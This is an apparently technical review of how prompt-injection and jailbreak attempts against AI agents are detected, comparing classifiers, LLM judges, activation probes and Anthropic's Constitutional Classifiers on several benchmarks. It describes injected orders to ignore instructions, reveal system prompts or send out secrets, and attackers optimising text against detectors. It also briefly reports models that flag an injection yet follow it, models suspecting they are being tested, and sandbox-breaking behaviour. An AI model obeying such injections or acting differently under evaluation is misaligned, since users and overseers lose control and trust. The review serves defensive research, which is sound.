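PIGuard's training set contains 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, including 65 of the 75 text attacks in the half of BIPIA reserved for training. It contains no attacks from the test half, which was used for the 95.1% in the table. The score rises only to 97.9% when attacks from both halves are used, so memorised attack strings explain little of PIGuard's success. But the attacks in both halves come from the same generator and appear in the same kinds of documents, so PIGuard was trained on inputs very similar to those in the test.

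The InjecAgent attacks allowed a cleaner comparison on τ-bench, where all the injected outputs have the same form. PIGuard's training set includes 53 of the 62 attacks, but only as short prompts, never inside tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing one of these 53 attacks and 55.8% of those containing one of the other nine. Nine attacks are too few for the small difference to be meaningful, but if training on the wording helped much, the first figure should have been clearly higher.

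Horizon-Labs, by contrast, trained its detector on five public datasets of injections planted in documents and tool responses. Liu searched those datasets and found no text from BIPIA's attacks, AgentDojo's attack templates or InjecAgent's instructions, yet the detector scores highest on both agent benchmarks. He concludes that detectors work on inputs similar in form to their training data, and that overlap in the attack text matters much less.

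The InjecAgent comparison supports this well because it involves a single detector. The contrast between Horizon-Labs and PIGuard is weaker evidence because the two detectors differ in other ways. Horizon-Labs is newer and larger, and it reads up to 2,048 tokens at once, while Liu truncated PIGuard's input at 512 tokens, following its documentation. Truncation probably isn't the main cause of the contrast, given how many AgentDojo attacks PIGuard flags at its default threshold.

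Prompt Guard 2 only partly fits the explanation. Its documentation mentions no training on agent inputs, but it catches more than half the injections on both agent benchmarks with almost no false alarms. AgentDojo's attacks tend to openly order the model to ignore its instructions, the kind of text Meta trained Prompt Guard 2 to recognise. Subtler attacks would probably get past it more often. Wolf Defender's AgentDojo score is also hard to interpret, because its developers evaluated it on a benchmark derived from AgentDojo's attacks and have not published its training data.

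Detection rates in deployment are likely to be lower than these. Liu calls his rates upper bounds because all the attacks are static, and an attacker who knew the detector would adapt to it. He also set a separate threshold for each benchmark using that benchmark's own harmless items, which favours the detectors. He tested no commercial services, so the results don't cover products like Microsoft's Prompt Shields.

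The tool outputs were also simulated, and real ones may be formatted quite differently. Format alone has a large effect on false alarms. When Liu removed YAML's field names from AgentDojo outputs, leaving only the values, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7% with almost no change in attacks caught. Sheltron accepts a label for a text's source, and labelling τ-bench outputs as tool results instead of "other" cut its false-positive rate from 85.6% to 4.4%. Operators can make such changes at no cost, but they don't make a poor detector good. With the field names removed, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo attacks at a 1% false-positive rate.

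### Judges that know the user's request

An LLM judge, a general language model prompted to decide whether something is an attack, can take the user's request into account, while most text classifiers don't receive it. Suppose a hotel's email includes the line "Reply with a copy of your passport." The judge can pass the line if the user asked the assistant to send the hotel whatever it needs, and flag it if the user only wanted to know the check-in time.

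Liu made two judges from small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each received the user's request and one tool output, and had to answer whether the output contained text that tried to make the assistant perform actions or tasks the user had not asked for. Liu instructed them to answer No to mere descriptions of procedures and to ordinary requests between people. A one-word answer gives no score to set a threshold on, so he used the probabilities that the model gave to the two possible answers:

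score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

At a 1% FPR, the Qwen judge caught 57.4% of injections on AgentDojo and 54.3% on τ-bench, while the Llama judge caught 55.3% and 78.3%. Llama's training data end six months before AgentDojo's release, so the model cannot have memorised that benchmark. Both judges did worse than Horizon-Labs and Wolf Defender, even though they are more than twenty times as large and so take far more compute to run on every tool output. The comparison with the other detectors is less certain because a few harmless outputs with high scores make the Llama judge's threshold unstable. The 95% interval for its AgentDojo result runs from 26.6% to 75.2%.

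These results don't show how much the user's request helps, because Liu doesn't report running the same judges without it. He did make that comparison for Sheltron, which can accept the user's goal in a separate field. Adding the goal raised Sheltron's AUROC on AgentDojo from 0.86 to 0.91 but lowered its detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate from 20.1% to 9.0%. On τ-bench, it raised the false-positive rate at the default threshold from 4.4% to 69.7%. Sheltron's developers don't document this use of the field, so the model may not have been trained for it.

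The two judges caught only 14.9% and 8.3% of injections on BIPIA, partly because of the attackers' goals. AgentDojo's attacks all try to trigger an action, such as sending money. BIPIA also has injections that change how the model answers the user's own question, for instance by reversing the text. The Qwen judge caught 69% and 61% of BIPIA's two groups of code attacks but only 1% of these altered answers. Liu asked the judges about extra actions and tasks, but an agent that gives an altered answer is still doing what the user asked, just badly.

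The prompt's wording is a weaker explanation for the judges' misses on another group of BIPIA attacks, which ask the model to do an unrelated, harmless task. These attacks seem to fall squarely under "tasks the user did not ask for", but the judges caught at most 20% of them. The exemption for ordinary requests between people may have let some through. Liu tried only one prompt, so a better one might catch more, though it is unknown how many false alarms it would add. Most classifiers also did poorly on this group. PIGuard, whose training included BIPIA data, caught 93%, and the next best, Prompt Guard 1, caught 39%.

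An injection that gives the agent an unrelated harmless task may only waste the user's time. An injection that alters the agent's answers can do more damage, for instance if a hotel's web page makes the agent report the wrong price. A check on tool calls would not catch this because the agent makes no suspicious call.

### Injections from live web pages

Researchers wrote all the attacks in these three benchmarks. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead collected most of the attacks in *BrowseSafe++* from the web. Several members of the team work at Perplexity, which offers its own browser agent. The benchmark has 38,675 pairs of pages. In 32,187 pairs, the injection comes from a live page that a browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. The rest come from the team's earlier benchmark, BrowseSafe. The team kept the wording of each injection and rewrote the page around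 it to protect privacy.

Each attacked page has a clean copy that is identical except for the injection. This avoids the weakness in the AgentDojo comparison, where attacked and harmless outputs may be different kinds of text.

The way the researchers found the injections probably makes the test easier, though. They began with pages that a classifier or one of 25 regular expressions had flagged as suspicious. Three large models then voted twice each on every page, and a page needed four of the six votes to stay in. The benchmark therefore excludes any injection that both initial filters missed or that the large models failed to recognise. One of those models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, was also one of the detectors tested.

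Browser agents read pages in different forms, so the benchmark provides four views of each page: its HTML, a simplified text version in Markdown, the accessibility tree (a structured list of the page's elements, originally for screen readers) and a screenshot. The researchers checked that the injection was still present in every view.

They tested sixteen general models, each prompted to act as a detector, and trained two small detectors of their own, called BrowseSafe-Guard. The detector for text has 0.8 billion parameters and learned from 29,500 of the pairs. Its loss function uses the pairing:

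L = ½ [BCE(f(x⁺), 1) + BCE(f(x⁻), 0)] + λ · softplus(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻))

In this formula, x⁺ is the attacked page, x⁻ is its clean copy, and f is the detector's score before conversion to a probability. BCE is binary cross-entropy loss, and softplus(z) = log(1 + e^z). The last term penalises the detector unless the attacked page scores well above its copy. With m = 0.5, a pair whose scores differ by 0.3 adds about 0.80 before weighting by λ, and a pair whose scores differ by 3 adds about 0.08. A cookie notice on both pages raises both scores by about the same amount, so the detector cannot reduce this term by treating the notice as a sign of an attack.

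The table below covers the 9,175 test pairs. Each cell gives the share of attacked pages flagged, then the share of harmless pages flagged. The first figure is calculated from the published accuracy and false-positive rate, using the fact that the test has equal numbers of attacked and harmless pages. It is approximate for Opus 5.5, which refused some pages.

| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree |
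|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% / 1.4% | 94% / 7.4% | 92% / 5.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% / 14.3% | 97% / 15.1% | 96% / 13.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% / 21.0% | 97% / 21.2% | 97% / 19.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99% / 25.3% | 98% / 21.0% | 99% / 27.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% / 4.0% | 77% / 3.8% | 77% / 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% / 66.9% | 94% / 68.7% | 98% / 71.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% / 1.4% | 16% / 6.5% | 14% / 4.7% |

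Even GPT-6 Astra, the best prompted model, flags about one harmless page in seven, which is too many for an agent that reads dozens of pages. BrowseSafe-Guard does much better and costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, roughly a hundredth as much as the cheapest frontier model. It catches about 97% of attacks in HTML and 83–84% in the other two text views at a stricter threshold, where its false-positive rate is around 1%. Chen and colleagues set that threshold in advance on training data, as an operator would have to.

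But this compares the company's own detector, trained on pages from the same collection, with models that received a single prompt and no tuning. PIGuard's results on BIPIA and AgentDojo show how much a detector's score can depend on familiarity with the test data. Each live injection in the benchmark has a date, so a harder test would be to train a detector on attacks from before a cutoff and score it on later ones. This would matter because new combinations of attack type, placement and goal kept appearing, and the total rose from 481 at the end of 2025 to 614 by September 2026.

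The view affects which attacks a detector catches, even when every view contains the full injection. On Markdown, detection fell by about 14 to 16 points for attacks that give the model a new role, override its preferences or lure it with claims about available tools, but by only 4 points for explicit orders to ignore earlier instructions. Combining views can catch more attacks. GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model from OpenAI, caught 73.7% of attacks in its best single view and 87.7% when an alarm in any of the three views counted. However, this method also combines the false alarms from all three views, and the model already flags 35% of harmless pages in the accessibility tree alone.

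Some models miss more attacks in screenshots than in the accessibility tree. GPT-5.4 nano caught only 25% of attacks from screenshots, compared with about 90% in the accessibility tree, where it also raised many false alarms. The BrowseSafe-Guard detector for screenshots caught about 93%, with a false-positive rate of 6.1%.

The benchmark spans dozens of languages, but English dominates, appearing in 34,457 of the injections and 29,999 of the pages. In 24.4% of pairs, the injection and the page share no language, usually because an English injection sits on a page in another language. The researchers report no detection rates by language, so it is unclear whether injections in Russian or Japanese are missed more often. Meta reports that the smaller Prompt Guard 2 had a lower AUROC on multilingual text than on English, which suggests that some detectors would lose accuracy on non-English injections.

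### Recognising an attack and resisting it

A model may recognise an injection when acting as a detector and still follow it when acting as an agent. Chen and colleagues gave fifteen models the same attacked pages in both roles, in separate runs. In 74% of cases where a model followed an injection, it also flagged the page as an attack in the detector run. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of pages, GPT-5.5 on 2.0% and GPT-6 Astra on 1.6%. This supports running detection as a separate step from the agent's task.

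The 19.7% overstates how often an attack would do its full damage. The researchers counted any movement towards the injected instruction, even a change of tone, as following it, and they had told the agents to complete every step without pausing for confirmation. In another test, which counted an attack as successful only if it achieved the attacker's whole goal, the original injections worked against Sonnet 5 on 2.1% of 1,024 tasks.

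That second test also shows how a detector can disrupt an agent's harmless tasks. Without a detector, the original injections succeeded on 4.0% of tasks against Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, compared with 1.4% when BrowseSafe-Guard screened its pages. But the detector also flagged 6.9% of clean pages, and the agent's completion rate on attack-free tasks dropped from 97.9% to 91.2%. On these fixed attacks, the detector therefore prevented fewer than three successful injections per hundred attacked tasks, while the agent completed over six fewer tasks per hundred harmless ones. An operator might accept this tradeoff if one successful attack could empty a bank account. The tradeoff also changes when attackers revise their injections, as the researchers' BrowseSafe-Adapt system does, because attacks on the undefended agent then succeed far more often.

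### Developers' own figures

Developers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an injection gets the agent to do what the attacker wants. This rate depends on both the model's own resistance and any safeguards around it, so comparing results with and without safeguards helps separate the two effects.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, the model performed similarly to or better than Claude Opus 5 on every injection test the company reports. Opus 5 was a clear advance on its predecessor. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes Anthropic's results on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. The 15-attempt rate was 5.5% for Opus 4.8, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark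 and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic also tested Opus 5 as a browser agent in its own software, and no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If those scenarios were a random sample of what the agent encounters, up to 2.3% of all scenarios could still be vulnerable, at 95% confidence.

Figures for earlier Claude models are available both with and without added safeguards. The Opus 4.5 figures come from Anthropic's own tests of its Chrome extension, and VentureBeat took the others from Anthropic's system cards.

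| Model and test | Without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 in Chrome, success rate of an internal attacker that combines known techniques | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, success within 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 as a browser agent, success per attempt | 31.5% | 0.5% |

The rows come from different tests and don't show a trend across models, but the model stays the same within each row. VentureBeat's figures imply that the Opus 4.8 safeguards prevented about 98% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. The quality of the safeguards matters, since an older set for Opus 4.5 only reduced the success rate from 8.0% to 7.6%.

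The Opus 4.6 result looks much worse partly because the attacker had 200 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker with 200 attempts would succeed at least once about 63% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because some scenarios are easier to attack than others, but a low success rate per attempt still offers limited protection against an attacker who can keep trying. The type of agent also matters. In a coding environment, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts without added safeguards.

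OpenAI's published results are harder to use. According to VentureBeat, its system card for GPT-5.5 covers known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services, and gives a robustness score instead of an attack success rate. A high score on known attacks doesn't show that the model would resist new ones.

In all these cases, the developer is testing its own product and chooses the setting and the safeguards. Anthropic's figures are still informative, especially where it used an adaptive attacker or published poor results such as the 57.1%. But they measure the safeguards together, so readers can't work out a detector's true-positive rate from them. They also leave out false alarms, so a safeguard that blocked every web page would score a perfect 0%. In Chen and colleagues' outside test, Opus 5.5 both flagged and followed the injection on 15.8% of pages. This figure uses the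 broad definition of following, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's results, but it shows how much the outcome depends on what the tester counts as following.

Models may also behave differently when they appear to be undergoing a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's November releases, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being evaluated. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

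## Detecting injections from the model's internal activity

Chen and colleagues found that a model that follows an injection can usually identify it when asked. Its internal activity may therefore show signs of the attack while it works as an agent, even if its reply does not. Several research groups look for these signs in the numbers a model computes to produce its reply. Such a detector can flag an attack before the model produces its first token, and it adds little computation if the model has to process the text anyway.

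### Linear probes

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. After each layer, the token has a new list of numbers, often several thousand long, called an activation vector. A linear probe is a small classifier that takes the vector h from one chosen layer and one chosen token and computes

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

The term w·h is the sum of the numbers in h, each multiplied by its weight; b shifts that sum, and σ converts the result into a probability.

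Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, and the probe had w = (2, −1) and b = −1. A harmless hotel page with h = (0.5, 1.5) gives 1 − 1.5 − 1 = −1.5, so p is about 0.18. A page containing an injection, with h = (2, 0.5), gives 4 − 0.5 − 1 = 2.5, so p is about 0.92. The points where p is 0.5 form a straight line, which is why the probe is called linear.

Researchers fit w and b on labelled examples with the same cross-entropy loss that text classifiers use. In the simplest method, each training step subtracts η(p − y)h from w and η(p − y) from b, where y is 0 for a harmless text and 1 for an attack, and η is a small step size. With η = 0.1, one step on the harmless hotel page lowers its p from 0.182 to 0.173. Training takes little compute because the language model stays unchanged, but the probe can only detect information that the model already represents in a form a weighted sum can extract.

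The weights can also come from a simple subtraction. *PVDetector* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) averages the activations for about 30 requests that break an agent's rules, subtracts the average for permitted requests, and scores new inputs along the resulting direction.

### PIShield

PIShield (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies a linear probe to the activation vector of the last token in the text under test. Only that vector can reflect the whole text, because in a text-generating model each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. The model that produces the vectors, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by default, receives the email or web page without the user's request.

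The training set has 10,000 clean texts and 10,000 contaminated ones. The clean texts are Wikipedia passages of 100 to 10,000 words and short inputs from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. The contaminated texts are either similar material with Alpaca instructions added or an Alpaca instruction on its own. The researchers fitted a probe at every layer on 80% of the data and kept layer 14, where the probe was most accurate on the other 20%.

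The table compares PIShield with other detectors, using results averaged over six clean datasets and eight attacked ones. PromptArmor uses an LLM as a judge, in this case GPT-4o-mini.

| Detector | Harmless texts flagged | Attacks caught | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.5% | 98.6% | 0.033 |
| PIGuard | 0.7% | 29.8% | 0.013 |
| PromptArmor | 1.3% | 54.1% | 1.044 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 10.1% | 24.1% | 0.012 |
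| Attention Tracker | 32.8% | 44.7% | 0.038 |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 40.3% | 91.3% | 0.012 |

These are excellent figures, but PIShield's probe learned to separate texts with instructions from texts without them, rather than attacks from harmless instructions, because none of its clean training texts contains an instruction. Meta gave up on a similar label for Prompt Guard because ordinary emails are full of requests. The clean test sets consist largely of reading passages, answer choices and short texts for language tasks, so the 0.5% is weak evidence of how PIShield would perform on an inbox where hotels ask guests to confirm their arrival times. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that legitimate instructions may cause false alarms.

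They also attacked their own detector. The simulated attacker had full access to the language model and the probe, and optimised the injected text both to control the model and to lower the probe's score. On four benchmarks, PIShield missed at most 2% of these attacks, compared with at most 1% of the standard attacks, which weren't optimised against it. Targeting the probe therefore gained the attacker almost nothing. Zou and colleagues suggest that the attacker's two goals conflict, because the probe detects the same features that make text work as an instruction. But a weak optimiser would produce the same result. Theirs ran for only 100 steps, and they don't report how often the optimised text still controlled the model.

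### Attention Tracker

*Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) uses the model's attention weights instead. Each layer of a language model contains several attention heads. For every token, a head distributes weights that add up to 1 over the text so far, and these weights determine how much information it takes from each earlier token. The paper reports that in certain heads, an injection draws the last token's attention away from the trusted instruction and towards the injected one.

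To find these heads, they used 30 random sentences, each paired with the instruction to say a certain word. They made an attacked copy of every sentence by adding a simple order to ignore that instruction. For each head, they measured the last token's attention to the trusted instruction and calculated the mean μ and standard deviation s for both groups. They kept a head only if

μ(harmless) − 4·s(harmless) > μ(attacked) + 4·s(attacked).

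Suppose a head's attention averages 0.60 on harmless texts and 0.20 on attacked ones, with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.04. The left side is 0.48 and the right side is 0.36, so the head stays. If the attacked average were 0.45, the right side would be 0.61 and the head would be dropped. In Llama 3 8B, about 0.3% of heads pass. Using only these heads gives an AUROC of 0.986 on the deepset data, compared with 0.821 for all heads.

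At runtime, the software calculates a focus score for each selected head:

focus = A(trusted) / (A(trusted) + A(untrusted)).

Here A is the total attention that the last token gives to each stretch of text. If a head gives 0.30 to the employee's request and 0.20 to a tool output, its focus is 0.6. If an injection changes these figures to 0.06 and 0.34, the focus drops to 0.15. The detector averages the scores and raises an alarm when the average falls below a threshold. (Hung and colleagues' paper uses A(trusted) alone, but their published code uses the ratio.)

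On two public datasets of mostly short prompts, Attention Tracker reached AUROCs of 0.97 to 1.00 with five different models. Hung and colleagues reported that longer data barely lowered the score. But in a later comparison by Zou and colleagues, it flagged 98–99% of harmless texts in two sets of long documents and almost none in the four sets of short ones.

*Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) tested Attention Tracker on AgentDojo's tool outputs and found an average AUROC of only 0.57 across the same five models. The test used 51 samples, and the study was sponsored by HiddenLayer, a security company where Kawasaki works. The researchers also found a plausible cause for the low score: in one model, Qwen2-1.5B, about 42% of heads paid more attention to the user's request when an AgentDojo attack was present, and Attention Tracker's selection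 rule discards all such heads.

Kawasaki and Lee therefore built a classifier that gives each head a positive or negative weight. It scored 0.94 on held-out AgentDojo samples when trained on AgentDojo, but only 0.62 to 0.65 on AgentDojo when trained on any of the three other datasets. Liu also found, in tests of text classifiers, that a detector worked best on inputs that resembled its training data.

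### Exposure probes, role probes and the Jacobian lens

An exposure probe predicts whether an agent's latest tool output contains an injection, regardless of whether the agent obeys it. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded tens of thousands of AgentDojo runs for most of the eight open models they studied. They read the activations at each turn, just before the model replied, and fitted a linear probe at every layer. They tested the probes on task types, attacks and system prompts that were all absent from training. AUROCs ranged from 0.934 to 0.979 and did not obviously depend on model size. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-2B, reached 0.979, and the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 reached 0.977.

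These figures slightly overstate performance because the researchers chose each model's best layer on the test data. The best layer also varied widely, from layer 2 of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B to layer 38 of 78 in GLM-5.2, so an operator has to search for it again with each new model. The harmless examples seem to include turns before the agent has called any tool, which are easy to tell apart from attacked turns.

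Two studies disagree about whether the signal depends on training the model to follow instructions. Zou and colleagues found no layer that worked in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had no such training, and concluded that the training is essential. But Dong and colleagues got AUROCs of 0.964 and 0.945 from base versions of two Qwen models. The studies used different models, inputs and measures, so either finding may be specific to its setting.

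Ye and colleagues built role classifiers, or role probes, to explain prompt injection, but the probes could also help detect it. They measure "Userness", the probability that the model represents a token as the user's words, and a high score on a tool output could trigger an alarm. The researchers sampled 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out secrets and grouped them by Userness. The attacks succeeded 2% of the time in the lowest group and 70% in the highest. The score is available before the model replies, but a colleague's email that sounds like a user's request might also score high and cause a false alarm.

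The Jacobian lens, a general research tool from Anthropic, translates activations into words. It uses a matrix that estimates how small changes in the vector at layer ℓ affect the vector at the final layer:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over many prompts and positions t′ ≥ t.

Multiplying h by this matrix roughly predicts its effect on the final layer. The model's output step can then turn the result into a ranked list of words. If "injection" or "fraud" ranks near the top while the model reads a web page, the model may have recognised an attack. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) describe a case from Anthropic's research in which the lens showed Claude Opus 4.5 identifying search results as an injection, although the model's reply never mentioned this. They turned the lens into a detector by training a classifier on how highly such words rank.

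### The presence of an injection and control by it

Gupta and Tembey compared all five methods on two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. They used 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless texts per model, all in the same template with a trusted task followed by external content. They then used GPT-5.6-luna to judge whether each model's response to an attack did what the attacker wanted. On Qwen, 800 attacks succeeded and 1,200 failed; on Gemma, 569 succeeded and 1,431 failed. The table gives separate AUROCs for successful and unsuccessful attacks, each measured against the same harmless texts.

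| Method | Qwen, successful | Qwen, unsuccessful | Gemma, successful | Gemma, unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Attention Tracker and PIShield do well on different attacks, but their scores on Qwen are nearly identical when all the attacks are combined (0.794 and 0.793). Reporting only the combined scores would hide this difference.

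An injection can be present in a text without controlling the model, because it takes control only if the model acts on it. In one example from the study, meeting notes contained a blunt order to drop all rules and reveal the system prompt. Qwen refused and offered to summarise the meeting. In another, a support ticket ended with an "internal note" containing an instruction to give likely administrator pages instead of a summary, and Qwen complied. A blatant order is easy for a probe to detect and easy for a well-trained model to reject, so a detector that checks only for an injection's presence can score highest on the attacks that do the least damage. Attention Tracker measures how much the untrusted text feeds into the start of the reply, which is closer to measuring control.

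Other studies that Gupta and Tembey cite support the distinction. A probe in the BASIS system separated attacked from harmless inputs perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, but the same probe's score predicted which attacks would succeed with an AUROC of only 0.707. A probe trained on attack success reached 0.953. Dong and colleagues' exposure probe correctly flagged 634 of Qwen3-8B's turns, and in 47% of those the model explicitly identified the risk but took no defensive action. To close this gap, they inserted a short warning into the model's reasoning whenever the probe flagged a turn. With the warnings, the success rate of difficult AgentDojo attacks fell from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero for Qwen3.5-27B.

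The comparison is weaker evidence about which method is best. Gupta and Tembey work for Operant AI, a security vendor, and they adapted the methods to a common format. PIShield normally receives only external text, but here it also received the trusted task, which is itself an instruction. It was also trained on 680 pairs of texts instead of 20,000 examples. The exposure probe was trained on AgentDojo's multi-turn runs but scored single prompts. The role probe measured resemblance to the system prompt instead of Userness. The Jacobian lens detector used the first 20 tokens of the reply, so it could not have stopped a reply before it began.

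The successful attacks also differ from the unsuccessful ones in wording. To get more successes, the researchers replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions, all made with one recipe. These make up 41% of the successful attacks on Gemma, so a detector that responded to the recipe's wording would seem to detect successful attacks. They make up only 7% on Qwen, too few to explain Attention Tracker's lead of 0.26. More general differences between blunt and subtle attacks could still explain part of that lead.

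The training target does not fully explain the pattern either. The exposure probe was trained to detect the presence of an injection, as PIShield was, but it scored higher on successful attacks with both models.

Attention Tracker had an AUROC of 0.949 in Gupta and Tembey's test but scored 0.57 in Kawasaki and Lee's test on AgentDojo. Gupta and Tembey clearly marked the trusted and untrusted text in a single prompt, which resembles the setting Attention Tracker was designed for. Kawasaki and Lee used structured tool outputs and didn't separate successful attacks from failed ones, so a high share of failures may have lowered their figure. Until someone scores successful and failed attacks separately on real tool outputs, the 0.949 is a poor guide to how well Attention Tracker detects injections inside an agent. Gupta and Tembey also give no detection rate at a low false-positive rate.

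### Shortcuts in probes

A probe can separate two sets of texts without detecting attacks. If the attacks come from one dataset and the harmless texts from another, they may differ in length, topic and formatting, and the model's activations reflect all of these. In the two-number example, suppose the second number rose with the length of the text. If every attacked training text were longer than every harmless one, the probe could learn to use only that number, and it would then flag long, harmless hotel brochures.

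The size of the vectors makes this more likely. Each vector in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 2,048 numbers, and a linear probe with that many weights can perfectly separate almost any set of up to 2,049 examples, even if the labels are random. Gupta and Tembey fitted PIShield on 680 pairs, or 1,360 examples, so a perfect fit to the training data would not show that the probe had learned to detect injections. Testing what it has learned requires new data without the same shortcut.

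Two 2026 studies found that this happens in practice, according to Gupta and Tembey. Max Fomin reported that activation probes can exploit dataset identity and that they perform substantially worse on a dataset left out of training. Yanhang Li, Fan and Zhuang examined a probe that detected injections in computer-using agents with an AUROC of 0.998, and found that length, position or visual appearance could explain that score.

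Kawasaki and Lee saw a similar drop. They trained a linear probe on each of four datasets. Each probe's AUROC averaged between 0.87 and 0.99 on new samples from its own dataset, but the overall average on the other three datasets was 0.58, close to chance. They read only the last layer, which Zou and colleagues had found isn't the best one for detection, so probes on a different layer might transfer better.

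Dong and colleagues argue that a larger training set reduces the problem, and note that the study by Li, Fan and Zhuang used only 80 agent runs. In their own experiments with Qwen3-8B, the gap between training and test AUROC narrowed as the training set grew, which they interpret as less reliance on shortcuts. But a narrower gap doesn't rule out a shortcut that works throughout AgentDojo, because such a shortcut would produce no gap. The probe's AUROC of 0.965 on two other agent benchmarks is stronger evidence, since a shortcut specific to AgentDojo shouldn't work on them. However, Gupta and Tembey's version of the exposure probe reached only 0.683 for Gemma across all attacks in their template, so a probe that transfers well to some new formats may not transfer well to others.

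A fairer test would pair each attack with a harmless version, as BrowseSafe++ does, but would replace the injection with a harmless sentence of the same length. Gupta and Tembey's shared template controls for layout but not for content or length.

### The access these detectors need

Only whoever runs the model can use any of the five methods. OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop closed models, already use activation classifiers against requests for harmful content.

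Attention Tracker also needs the attention weights, which fast attention software doesn't normally keep. In Kawasaki and Lee's measurements with a 2,048-token input, storing the weights for every pair of tokens raised peak memory from 1.7 GB to 9.6 GB, compared with 2.2 GB for a linear probe. The extra memory grows with the square of the input's length, so 32,768 tokens would require about 2,000 GB. The detector uses only the last token's weights, so storing only those would avoid most of the extra memory, but Kawasaki and Lee did not build software that does this.

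A company that rents a closed model can run a small open model alongside it and probe the small one instead. Dong and colleagues used Qwen3-8B to process the recorded runs of other agents, and a probe on Qwen3-8B detected injections about as well as probes on the agents' own activations. Running the small model on everything the agent reads adds computation. The small model can reveal that a text contains an injection, but its attention weights are not direct evidence of whether the closed model is following that injection.

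## Detecting jailbreak attempts in conversations

Jailbreak detection differs from injection detection because the attacker is the user, whose instructions are normally legitimate. The harm lies in the model's reply. A pharmacy student and a poisoner might both begin by asking how a toxin affects the body, and their conversations differ only in how much the answers help someone make the toxin. A jailbreak detector therefore has to assess content, and it can check the reply as well as the request. Users can reword a refused request and try again within seconds.

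Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden requests. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers* that a non-expert who wants to make a chemical weapon needs detailed answers to many questions and can't check whether they are correct. A jailbreak that works once or twice is of limited use to such a person, but a universal one effectively removes the model's safeguards. Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers to stop universal jailbreaks.

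### From written rules to training conversations

The system starts from a constitution, a list of plain-language rules describing permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, the permitted categories include explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, while the forbidden ones include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. The permitted categories help prevent over-defence, since a classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry could learn to treat all chemistry as an attack.

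The researchers use a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse, to write requests in every category and then harmful and harmless replies to them. Another model removes any refusals. Software then creates more examples by translating and paraphrasing the existing ones, changing the system prompt and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model given descriptions of jailbreak techniques adds new attacks, some of them spread over several turns. The researchers also add harmless requests and replies collected from contractors.

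When a new threat appears, developers can edit the rules and generate new training data without collecting real attacks first. In experiments, classifiers generally caught more jailbreaks when trained on more data or on data rewritten in more ways.

### Scoring a reply as the model writes it

The first version uses two fine-tuned language models as classifiers. The input classifier classifies everything sent to the model before the model replies. It also learns to block attempts to set up a code with the model, because the output classifier reads only the reply and might not be able to decode it.

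The output classifier can't wait for the end of the reply, since users expect text to appear as the model writes it. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and the system stops the reply if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Its training loss is

L = λ · L_NTP + Σ BCE(y, p_t), summed over every token t.

Here y is 1 if the complete reply is harmful and 0 if not, p_t is the estimate after t tokens, and BCE is binary cross-entropy. L_NTP is the usual next-token prediction loss, which the researchers include with weight λ to guard against overfitting.

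The definition of p_t changes during training:

p_t = (1 − ω) · s_t + ω · max(s₁, …, s_t).

Here s_t is the classifier's raw score at token t, and ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. The maximum reflects how the system works in use, where a single score above the threshold stops the reply. If the scores are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 and the threshold is 0.6, the reply stops at the second token, and the low score at the third makes no difference. But training on the maximum alone can be unstable, because only the highest-scoring token so far affects it. Starting from the individual scores avoids this problem.

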